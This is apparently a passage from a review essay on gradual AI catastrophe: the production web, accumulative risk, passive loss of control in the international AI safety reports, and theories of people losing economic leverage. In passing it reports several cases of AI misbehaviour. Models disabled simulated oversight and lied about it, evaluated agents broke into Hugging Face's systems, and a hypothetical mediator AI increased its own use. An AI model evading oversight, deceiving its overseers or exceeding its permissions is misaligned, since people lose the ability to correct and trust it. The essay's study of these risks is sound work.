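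A more basic problem with the production web is timing. While courts can still enforce rulings against the companies, the companies have done little that anyone could sue them for. In the 2021 version, people can't make a legal case against them because they supply so many cheap goods, and competition law relies on a standard of consumer welfare. By the time the companies do a lot of harm, they can ignore court orders, and if humans go extinct, nobody is left to bring a claim.

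Liability for the final damage would therefore probably not have stopped the web. Liability for earlier conduct might have done more, such as making companies pay for failing to keep records that people could read, or for running facilities that people couldn't shut down. A court could enforce those duties while the companies still needed banks, customers and permits, without waiting for a catastrophe or deciding who had caused one. Countries would still have to apply those duties together. In one variant of the 2021 story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries either relax theirs or fall behind.

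## Smaller harms that add up to a catastrophe

In the production web, people lose control to one industry that outgrows them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead described a catastrophe that builds up from several separate problems, including fake videos, hacking, surveillance and unstable markets. Most of these problems already exist, and few people would say that any one of them threatens humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh argued that together they could threaten it, because each can make society less able to cope with the others.

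### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk decisive if the catastrophe would be abrupt and large-scale. One of her examples is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

An accumulative risk comes from a long series of less severe disruptions. These gradually weaken society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh also contrasted how harm spreads in accumulative risks and in decisive ones, which come from abrupt catastrophic events.

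| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm grows | One system's actions spread rapidly through all of society | Local harms build up and combine, often after a delay |
| What AI connects to | One superintelligence reaches all critical infrastructure | Various AI systems each reach some critical infrastructure |
| Feedback | The system's actions keep reinforcing its own goals | Changes in politics, the economy and AI reinforce one another |

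Kasirzadeh thought the focus on decisive events had wrongly separated extinction from "social" or "ethical" AI risks such as bias and lost privacy. She cited a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If social harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, people who work on them are also reducing existential risk.

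Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in total. This definition rules out the accumulative route regardless of the evidence. Some earlier writers had considered slow routes. Kasirzadeh acknowledged several examples, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that Bostrom's 2002 classification already included a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Kasirzadeh added a route that runs through harms AI ethics researchers were already studying.

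### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh called her scenario "perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the 2024 preprint, it takes place in 2035, when AI runs much of city life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

By then it is almost impossible to tell AI-generated fakes from real recordings, and propagandists use them to influence elections and deepen divisions. Criminals use AI to break into household devices, at first to steal identities, but the networks of hijacked devices later become capable of attacking power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

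Governments, including democratic ones, adopt AI surveillance in the name of national security. People censor themselves when they know the state is watching them, and in several countries they stop trusting the media and public institutions. Surveillance also infringes their rights directly by invading their privacy and subjecting them to discriminatory profiling. In finance, AI helps create risky investments that are hard to tell from safer ones, and trading algorithms magnify market swings. Both do the most damage in weak economies that also face cyberattacks, and they further reduce trust in the financial system.

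Kasirzadeh explained some of the links between these problems and left others implicit. Cyberattacks would give governments a reason for more surveillance, for example, and a government that nobody trusts would struggle to correct a false story. But some of the problems might weaken each other. Surveillance could help police catch the hackers, and people who distrust everything they see may be harder to fool with a fake video. The scenario leaves out such effects, and Jedlička objected that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026).

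The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Essential services stop, fragile markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order easily. AI faults that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

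The sudden collapse in Christiano's scenario also follows a slow build-up, but his scenario depends on AI systems that seek influence, and Kasirzadeh's does not.

### How accumulation differs from ordinary trouble

All societies have some fraud, crime and distrust, but they rarely collapse. It is also normal for one problem to cause another. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) calls this a second-order effect and gives the example of mass unemployment leading to political instability. Chin distinguishes it from non-linear risks, in which small failures interact and produce a result out of proportion to any of them. For instance, a minor disruption might bring down a highly optimised supply chain. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is more specific than either of these because it requires the harms to reduce society's ability to recover.

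Suppose that each year new problems add 5 points of damage to a society, and the society repairs 10 per cent of its existing damage. It collapses if damage exceeds 120. Damage settles at 50, where repairs equal new damage. A shock that adds 60 points brings the total to 110, so the society survives.

If distrust then halves the repair rate to 5 per cent, damage starts rising even though new problems arrive no faster than before. After five years it is about 61, and the shock that the society could once have survived would destroy it. Without a shock, damage would level off at 100 and the society would never collapse, so a long calm period would not show that it was safe.

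A shock of 80 points would have destroyed this society even before the repair rate fell. The cyberattack in the perfect storm might be that severe, since a blackout across three continents could be catastrophic for a healthy society too. If so, the attack would explain most of the catastrophe, and the years of propaganda and surveillance would add little. Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a shock that a more resilient society would survive, and her scenario doesn't show that this attack is one.

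Accumulative and decisive risks are hard to separate in practice. Kasirzadeh compared accumulative risk to the gradual build-up of nuclear weapons. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adopted Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) but used nuclear war as an example of decisive risk. Both choices are reasonable, because Kasirzadeh was describing the growth of the stockpiles and Vredenburgh the effects of using them.

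### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh claimed that accumulating harms could cross a critical threshold, but she left estimating that threshold to other work. She suggested that researchers could use risk assessments, historical trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring. She also did not specify which warning signs would show that a society was getting close. The 2025 journal version still lists both problems as questions for further research.

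Without a stated threshold, the hypothesis is hard to refute. If society survived another 50 years of AI-related harms, a supporter could say that it had not reached the threshold yet. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that her model was too complex to be useful. She replied that its complexity made it more realistic, and proposed computer simulations to refine it. But a simulation needs figures for how strongly each harm worsens the others. Halving the repair rate in the invented example changes the outcome completely, and such a rate would be very hard to measure for a real society.

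Researchers could still test parts of the hypothesis. If AI-related harms are reducing resilience, societies should take longer to recover from similar shocks as those harms grow. Researchers could track how long cities take to restore power after storms, or hospitals to resume normal work after cyberattacks. If recovery didn't slow over a decade of growing harms, that would count against the hypothesis, at least for those services. Slower recovery would support it, although ageing equipment or smaller budgets could also be the cause.

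Waiting for real shocks is a dangerous way to find out whether a system is robust. Vredenburgh uses a financial crisis as the model for accumulative risk. Decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not prompt stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves were too low. Since the financial crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock.

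A similar test could check whether a hospital can treat patients for a week without its AI systems. This would reveal more about resilience than a count of past AI failures would. Testing a whole society would be much harder, and Vredenburgh acknowledged that researchers still need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

### Whether the collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh also considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replied that the modern world is much more interconnected, and pointed to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast. But an existential catastrophe also has to be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

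*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic but recoverable. One of its examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people. The paper also cites researchers who considered an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation possible but extremely unlikely.

A better argument that a collapse would be permanent is that if every society fell at once, none would be left to help. Past collapses left other societies intact, and these could preserve knowledge and trade with the survivors. In the perfect storm, though, the attack hits the grids of only three continents, so the market crash and the wars would have to bring down societies elsewhere. The scenario is a fairly good argument that several AI-related harms could turn one attack into a global disaster, but a much weaker one that humanity would never recover.

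### Collapse and enfeeblement

In the perfect storm scenario, the power grid, markets and governments stop working. Under enfeeblement they keep working, perhaps better than ever, but people no longer direct or understand them. Survivors of a collapse might still govern themselves, though in far worse conditions, while an enfeebled population could be comfortable but have no say in what happens to it.

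Enfeeblement would probably be harder to notice than fraud, blackouts or surveillance, because victims of those harms complain and journalists report on them. People would know about some of those harms, though they could still miss the combined effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that harm can develop through many decisions without any single event that reveals the overall process. People in an enfeebled society might have few complaints, because people usually hand a task to AI when it does the task well, and they might never suffer a disaster that made them reconsider.

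Accumulating harm can be almost as hard to see when society loses a safety margin rather than a service. In Vredenburgh's banking example, customers would have noticed nothing while reserves fell. Similarly, if a power company let go of the engineers who could restart its grid by hand, the lights would stay on until something went wrong.

That example also shows how enfeeblement could contribute to a collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists enfeeblement among "accumulative systemic risks", alongside mass unemployment and concentration of power. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't include lost skills, although they would fit her argument better than some of the problems she chose. A shortage of engineers slows recovery from a blackout directly, while discriminatory profiling does so only through several intermediate steps.

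### Why no single decision looks dangerous

Vredenburgh was responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had set out several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, technical limits prevent anyone from building extremely capable systems. Vredenburgh objected that this would not remove accumulative risk, which comes from using AI throughout society and doesn't depend on superintelligence.

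In another, a serious accident persuades the public to support a ban. Vredenburgh thought this less likely for some accumulative risks, because a system that absorbs every shock until it is close to collapse may not produce a warning accident. The perfect storm scenario offers more hope of a warning, since its cyberattacks get steadily worse for years before the final one.

Governments might instead follow a precautionary principle, which in Vredenburgh's rough version forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But it is difficult to decide what counts as one policy. Suppose a regulator rejects any use of AI that adds more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 1,000 companies each propose a use that independently adds 0.01 per cent. The regulator approves all of them, and the combined chance is about 9.5 per cent. Many of these uses, such as a system that helps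 doctors or improves a public service, would be clearly worthwhile if considered one at a time, even though their combined risk might justify a ban.

Vredenburgh argued that the principle doesn't settle which view to take, and doubted that politicians would take the longer one, given their record on climate change. A regulator could limit the total risk and make companies compete for shares of it, much as some governments do with carbon emissions. This would be harder than with emissions, which can be measured in tonnes, because the regulator would need to know how much each use of AI adds to the risk of collapse, and that may depend on which other uses it has already approved.

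## Passive loss of control in the international safety reports

A regulator trying to limit the total risk from AI would need an account of the evidence that companies and other governments also took seriously, and the international AI safety reports are the best-known attempt to provide one. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series in November 2023, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The reports introduced the idea of slow failure to officials who might never read a paper on the production web. But they contain very little about slow failures in which AI systems don't resist anyone and people stop checking them.

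### Who wrote the reports

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100.

For the first two reports, 30 governments, including those of China and the United States, nominated experts to a panel that commented on drafts. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, was the only one of the 30 countries not on the panel for the 2026 edition. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft reviewed both full editions.

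The reports' wording carries weight because many potential critics had a chance to challenge it. A government can't easily dismiss a claim as one laboratory's opinion if its own nominee reviewed the draft. But Bengio and the writers had full discretion over the content, and each report includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the governments involved.

Some of the contributors had written about slow failure. Christiano was a senior adviser on the interim report, and Russell advised on all three reports. Mazeika helped to write the first two. Kasirzadeh joined the writing group for the 2026 edition, as did Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. We can't tell from these roles which passages any of them wrote or agreed with.

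### Pressure to delegate in the 2024 report

Bengio's interim report describes loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm. The report says this could happen through a combination of technical and social causes. Developers can't reliably make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, and people may be under pressure to delegate decisions to those systems.

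The experts said delegation could be dangerous because economic pressure may favour automation despite its harmful effects, and because people who rely too much on AI agents will find it harder to oversee them. They were also concerned about governments, armies and courts automating their decisions.

This is a short version of the arguments about corporate and military competition. But the experts presented delegation mainly as something that could make dangerous agents harder to control. They had no separate name for cases where people lose control even though the agents never resist. Much of the section is about whether future agents would seek power or avoid being switched off.

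### Four societal risk factors

Elsewhere, the interim report lists four features of the AI industry and its regulation that make many different harms more likely or more severe.

Developing a leading model is very expensive, but supplying it to one more user is cheap, so the company with the best model may quickly win much of the market. This rewards speed and weakens the incentive for safety, because a company that adopts strict safety standards may fall behind if its rivals don't. Countries may also loosen their rules to attract AI companies.

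By the time a government closes a gap in its rules, AI may have changed enough to make the new rule outdated.

Liability for harm caused by an AI system is hard to determine. Developers often keep their training data and methods secret, and a system may do something nobody programmed it to do. Data providers, model developers and the businesses that deploy the system may all have contributed to the harm. This resembles what Critch and Russell called diffusion of responsibility.

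Nobody fully knows how companies train AI models or how people use them. This makes it harder to notice malfunctions and misuse, and to establish who is liable. General-purpose AI also lacks the kind of widely accepted standards that regulators of medicines and energy can rely on.

Suppose hospitals let an AI system decide when patients can go home. The developer released it early to beat a rival, and the regulator is still writing rules for the previous version. When a patient dies after being sent home too soon, the family can't find out whether the hospital or the developer was at fault. No authority knows how many hospitals have stopped reviewing the system's decisions.

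The harm in this example is the patient's death. The four conditions made it more likely, but none of them would have hurt anyone if the system had made good decisions. That is why the experts called them risk factors instead of risks. The same conditions could also contribute to fraud or cyberattacks, so listing them as separate risks would count some harms twice.

The experts didn't consistently distinguish risks from risk factors. They wrote that a lack of control is not harmful in itself but makes various harms much more likely, which fits their own definition of a risk factor. Yet they listed loss of control as a risk. The view of Hendrycks and colleagues that losing self-government is itself a catastrophe could justify that choice, but the experts didn't make this argument.

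They also discussed only technical solutions, while acknowledging that political, legal and social measures were equally important. They therefore did not explain what governments could do about the four social causes of AI risk they described. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues again discussed competition, slow regulation and unclear liability, but as challenges for risk management. They included the problem of tracking AI use in a broader complaint that outsiders lack information about how companies develop and deploy AI.

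### How the 2025 report defined passive loss of control

Bengio's 2025 report was the first in the series to distinguish active from passive loss of control. Loss of control is active if AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. A diagram sorts scenarios by whether the systems do this and, if they do, whether someone designed or instructed them to.

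The experts gave two reasons why people in passive scenarios stop meaningfully overseeing the decisions they delegate to AI systems. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee them or have enough reason to try. Alternatively, people may trust the systems so much that they stop checking the decisions when nothing requires them to. The experts added that competition could lead companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

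It matters whether people are unable to check an AI system's decisions or have no reason to. Suppose a bank's AI system decides 10,000 loan applications a day, and a person needs 10 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 210 full-time employees. The bank could hire them, but a rival that didn't would have lower costs. If the bank hires only 10 reviewers, they can check just under 5 per cent of the decisions.

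A law requiring all banks to review their loans would solve this problem, because no bank would gain by skipping the reviews. It might not help if the reviewers trusted the system so much that they approved everything without reading it, and it would not help with decisions that people have to make in a fraction of a second.

The 2025 definitions also don't fit together very well, as the bank example shows. The experts defined control as the *ability* to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it, and they reserved "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it. A bank that could hire more reviewers tomorrow still has control in this sense, even if it checks nothing today. It would lose control only if it could no longer return to human review, perhaps because nobody remembered how to assess a loan. Passive loss of control therefore depends on the same claim about irreversible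 dependence as the corporate argument by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Some cases are also hard to classify as active or passive. In Critch and Russell's story "The Corrupt Mediator", the loss of control looks passive because governments delegated their negotiations willingly and the software never resisted them. But the software had learned to increase its own use, and the complicated agreements it produced undermined the governments' control. A misaligned system can therefore cause a passive loss of control.

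### Why passive scenarios got so little space

After distinguishing passive from active loss of control, the experts devoted most of the rest of the section to the active kind, because researchers discussed it more often. They asked whether future systems would be able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. The answers would be of little help in assessing passive scenarios, because people can stop checking a system even if it can't deceive them. It would be more useful to know which decisions people have delegated, how often they overrule the system, and how long they would need to take the decisions back.

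The experts acknowledged that passive scenarios had received "particularly limited study". They also said that researchers had described only in general terms how either kind of loss of control might lead to catastrophe.

A report that summarises existing research will contain less about a subject that few people have studied. But if governments and funders use the report to decide what to study next, the subject may continue to be neglected. In 2025 the experts listed passive scenarios as a gap in the evidence, which was a sensible way to reduce this problem.

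### What changed in the 2026 report

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues mentioned passive loss of control in a footnote to the section on loss of control. The footnote limits that section to active scenarios and refers readers to a section on human autonomy, where they "partly" discussed similar scenarios. It describes passive loss of control as the result of widespread over-reliance on AI and doesn't mention competition or decisions too fast to check.

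Bengio and colleagues used "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity for self-rule, which requires values that are really the person's own, the freedom to act on them, and the competence to make decisions. Their evidence is mostly about individuals, such as doctors who became worse at detecting tumours without AI after getting used to its help. They also discussed people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

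People can lose individual autonomy without losing collective control, and vice versa. A bank's employees might have excellent judgement and be fully in charge of their own lives while nobody oversees the bank's lending. Someone could also become unhealthily attached to a chatbot that its developer fully controls. Research on individuals is still relevant, because people with poor judgement will be poor overseers, but it can't show whether an institution could take back the decisions it has delegated.

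Bengio and colleagues came closest to describing slow failure when they discussed gaps in the evidence. They reported the view that declining skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors and gradually weaken institutional accountability. They also mentioned that harm to individuals' autonomy might accumulate across society until it crossed a threshold, an idea much like Kasirzadeh's. They called these possibilities "highly speculative" and noted that researchers had no way to measure such combined effects.

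The 2026 edition is also less useful for assessing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis because it narrowed its scope to risks that arise from the most advanced AI. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage as subjects of their own. This is reasonable, since the edition is meant to complement other assessments that cover these broader concerns. But if ordinary harms can add up to a catastrophe, someone has to consider them together with the more exotic ones.

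Two other changes made the account of loss of control more relevant to passive scenarios, although Bengio and colleagues were writing about active ones. First, they defined loss of control to include cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. This definition fits dependence on AI better than the 2025 one, because a society that relies on AI for its food supply might be able to switch it off, but only by letting people go hungry.

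Second, they gave more attention to where people deploy AI. They wrote that the danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. For instance, an agent that can rent computing power has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Limiting access and permissions may be expensive, so competition could lead companies to allow too much. Delegation can thus make active loss of control easier, as the experts had suggested in 2024.

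### Do current systems pose a risk?

The experts' judgement that AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control is now more than two years old. The most recent international assessment is *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from a different body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established this panel, which has 40 experts and is co-chaired by Bengio.

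| Date | Source | Judgement on AI systems at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | No significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities are limited |
| January 2025 | First full report | Not capable of undermining human control |
| February 2026 | Second full report | No immediate risk, but early signs of relevant capabilities |
| September 2026 | UN panel | No assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control |

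By February 2026, models had disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests and then made false statements about doing so. Bengio and colleagues still thought that AI systems couldn't operate autonomously for long enough, or combine the necessary skills well enough, to escape human control. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

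That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside a laboratory. People stopped the agents. The panel warned that they might not be able to stop more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

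The panel's conclusion is more worrying than February's, partly because of new evidence and partly because the panel defines loss of control more broadly. Its definition covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, including one that lasts only a weekend. The February definition covers only incidents in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

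The breach is mainly evidence about active loss of control, since the agents pursued a goal that nobody had intended. The panel also found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so human carelessness contributed too. But this doesn't show that people had become dependent on the agents or unable to do without them.

We can't tell from any of the four judgements how much risk there is of passive loss of control. The first three are based largely on what AI systems couldn't yet do. Limited capabilities are some reassurance about passive scenarios too, because people have less reason to hand important decisions to a system that often fails. But people can trust a mediocre system too much, and a system can be good enough to replace a loan officer long before it could evade a security team. A government would therefore be wrong to read "no immediate risk" as an assessment of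 its own dependence on AI.

### Recording disagreement without settling it

All three reports describe opinion on loss of control as divided. In the 2024 report, some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because of its severity. The 2025 report changes "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" but doesn't explain the change or give the number of experts who hold each view.

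Reporting the disagreement meant that people who consider human extinction plausible could work on the same document as people who consider it far-fetched, and that governments with different policies could all use it. It also helps readers see what the disagreement is about. Bengio and colleagues traced it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Researchers can investigate each of these expectations, which a compromise estimate would have hidden.

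The disadvantage of reporting only the range of opinion is that a government can learn very little from it about how worried to be. Suppose 100 experts answer a survey. If 90 call loss of control implausible, 5 call it likely and 5 fall in between, the summary in the reports is accurate. It is equally accurate if 90 call it likely and only 5 call it implausible. A government might reasonably spend far more on prevention in the second case, but it couldn't tell from the reports which case was closer to actual expert opinion.

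The reports also make no policy recommendations. Bengio told Transformer, as a researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement on AI would be in countries' rational interest. He also thought that people paid too little attention to how companies could use AI to preserve monopolies, or politicians to strengthen their hold on power. Leaving such views out of the reports probably makes them easier to use for governments that would reject his advice.

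Neither report gives a range of expert opinion on passive loss of control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report explicitly limits its account of expert disagreement to active scenarios, and the corresponding section of the 2026 report covers only those. Readers therefore can't tell from the reports whether experts consider passive loss of control more likely than the active kind, less likely, or too poorly defined to estimate.

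## What the 2025 accounts of lost human leverage added

The first full international report, published in January 2025, warned that people might stop checking what AI systems decide. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same month by Kulveit, Douglas and four co-authors, warned that even if people kept checking and complained about what they found, companies and governments might no longer have a reason to listen. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers, and AI could end that need. In April, *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), compared the outcome to life in countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. Both works are mainly about people losing the leverage that their labour gives them.

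### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues thought people had even more influence because institutions can't run without them. For instance, nobody has to campaign for coffee shops, because people spend some of their wages on coffee, which makes it worthwhile for farmers, shippers and baristas to supply it. They thought this implicit influence was easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it. Without such a society for comparison, their claim is also hard to test.

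In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and most consumers get their money from work. If AI did the work, people would lose influence as customers as well as employees. This could begin before AI was able to do the work well. Once a job looks likely to disappear, companies spend less on training people for it and fewer people choose to learn it, which makes automation more attractive. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire a person, and few such requirements apply to AI systems.

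Governments need people to carry out orders as well as to pay taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. Machines that reliably obeyed would remove both limits. This part of the argument assumes the AI works as intended, since an unreliable machine army would give a ruler less freedom.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs have always needed living people to pass them on, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep such a belief going. Kulveit and colleagues gave Sydney as an early example of culture spreading through machines. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later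 models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent such behaviour.

People could be richer than ever while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues called relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get basic necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues considered even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

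### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argued that influence between institutions can run in any direction. If the economy stopped serving people, voters could ask the government to step in, but companies that profit from replacing people could also use their money to sway government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

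Even a measure that succeeds in protecting people can create a new weakness. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues called this shifting the burden. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content could create the same problem, since officials would gain more control over what citizens see. Giving voters more direct power over the government would make it more responsive, but also more vulnerable to whoever shapes voters' opinions.

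These examples show that a remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another, but they don't show that it must. Many democracies pay pensions and regulate broadcasting without becoming tyrannies. The argument is strongest if the economy, the state and culture all come to need people less at about the same time, because people could not then rely on any of them to correct the others. If governments automated more slowly than companies, voters would have more time to act.

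### Governments that live on oil

Drago and Laine started with companies, where they predicted "pyramid replacement", in which AI first does the work of junior staff, so companies hire fewer of them. As AI improves, companies lay off successive layers of employees until only the top executives are left, and eventually some boards might replace even them.

Drago and Laine also expected money to become more powerful. An investor today has to find talented people and persuade them to help, which gives people without money a way to rise. If anyone who can pay for computing power can run copies of the best AI researcher, the investor no longer needs those talented people. They concluded that whoever was rich when AI replaced labour might keep their advantage permanently.

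Drago and Laine expected AI revenue to affect governments in a similar way to oil revenue. A government funded by taxes on its citizens gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make people more productive. A government funded by oil earns nothing extra from a better school, but needs to extract the oil and get it to port. Political scientists call countries with oil-funded governments like this rentier states, and the "resource curse" is the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

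Oil states with similar revenues can have very different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource revenues slightly above $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine took this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argued that rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states because they feared revolt.

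Oil revenue therefore weakens one reason to look after people but leaves others in place. Omanis had some leverage even though the government didn't depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine replied that rulers could return to repression once the threat of revolt had passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolt hopeless. If so, AI would remove both the fear of revolt that apparently protected Omanis and the dependence on taxes that oil had already weakened.

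### A skilled population with nothing to bargain with

In a country where AI does all the paid work, people could still keep their skills. Schools could be excellent, amateur engineers could practise running the power stations, and newspapers could explain government policy accurately. This population would not be enfeebled. If the government decided to halve everyone's income, people would understand what was happening but might still be unable to stop it.

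A strike gives people less leverage over a government when much less of its revenue comes from their work and spending. Suppose a government collects $1,000 billion a year, including $600 billion from people's work and spending. A general strike that stopped all of this would cost it $50 billion a month, so it would probably grant a one-off demand costing $20 billion. After automation, the government still collects $1,000 billion a year, but only $12 billion comes from people. The same strike would then cost it $1 billion a month, and people would have to strike for 20 months to cost the government $20 billion.

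People's skills might still help them if they owned farms and power stations, because they could then support themselves. But if AI businesses had already outbid them for land and energy, they would have nowhere to use those skills.

People can also have leverage without much skill. Nurses who could no longer do their jobs without software could still close a hospital by striking, as long as it needed them at the bedside. Practising without AI would restore their skills, but it would not give leverage to skilled people whose work nobody needs.

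### Comparison with the accounts of 2019 to 2024

| Account | What drives the process | Does AI have to be misaligned? | What people mainly lose | Why they can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019), measurable proxies | Pursuit of goals that are easy to measure | Yes, in that systems pursue poor proxies for what people want | Understanding and influence over outcomes | Problems become too complex to reason out |
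| Christiano (2019), influence-seeking systems | Training that happens to reward influence-seeking | Yes | Command of the systems they depend on | Too many systems fail at once, or orders stop having any effect |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), enfeeblement | Competition and convenience | No | Skill and self-government | They can no longer run things without AI |
| Critch and Russell (2023), production web | Competition between automated companies | Yes, for human extinction to be likely | Oversight, then bargaining power | They depend on the companies by the time they agree to act |
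| Kasirzadeh (2024) | Social harms that worsen one another | No | Resilience | A shock causes a collapse |
| International report (2025), passive loss of control | Speed, complexity, excessive trust and competition | No | Oversight | They can no longer return to human review |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | Incentives in the economy, culture and the state | No | Bargaining power | The institutions that might help need them less too |
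| Drago and Laine (2025) | Incentives of governments, companies and the rich | No | Bargaining power and the chance to rise | They have nothing to withhold, and revolt may be hopeless |

Much of this was not new. Most of the earlier accounts had included the idea that companies must automate to keep up with their rivals. Critch and Krueger had written in 2020 that humanity might lose its "trade leverage" to a self-sufficient machine economy, and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues quoted Critch and Russell's summary of the production web and said it matched their own scenario.

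The 2025 accounts mainly added an explanation of why institutions had served people. Critch and Russell had used the loss of human workers and customers to explain why one group of companies became dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues applied the same reasoning to armies, courts, tax systems and culture, and argued that people losing influence in one could cause them to lose it in the others. Kasirzadeh had also described problems that reinforce one another, but in her scenario society breaks down, while Kulveit and colleagues described institutions that could keep working very well for someone or something else.

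The 2025 accounts also depend less on AI systems having the wrong goals. The companies in the production web use up the oxygen because of objectives their AI systems learned by accident. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a ruler or an owner could neglect most people while every AI system did what it was told. Better technical alignment would not prevent this, and more obedient AI might make it easier.

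However, the two works disagree about who ends up in control. Drago and Laine mostly describe a world in which a few people hold nearly all the power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that power would pass from humans in general to AI systems. The difference affects what people could do about the loss of power, because a rich minority could in principle be persuaded to share its wealth, but persuasion would not help if no human could direct the economy any longer.

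### Can people keep power without being needed?

The most obvious objection is that people can have legal power without working. Retired people vote, and governments listen closely to them. Shareholders receive dividends from companies they don't work for. If citizens kept their votes and owned shares in AI companies, they might do well even if nobody needed their labour.

Drago and Laine could reply that retired people live in countries that still depend on workers, and that those workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. Votes and property rights also have to be enforced, and in the past a government that ignored them risked strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. The disagreement is about whether legal power would last without that threat. No country has tried to govern a population it didn't need at all, so the answer is uncertain.

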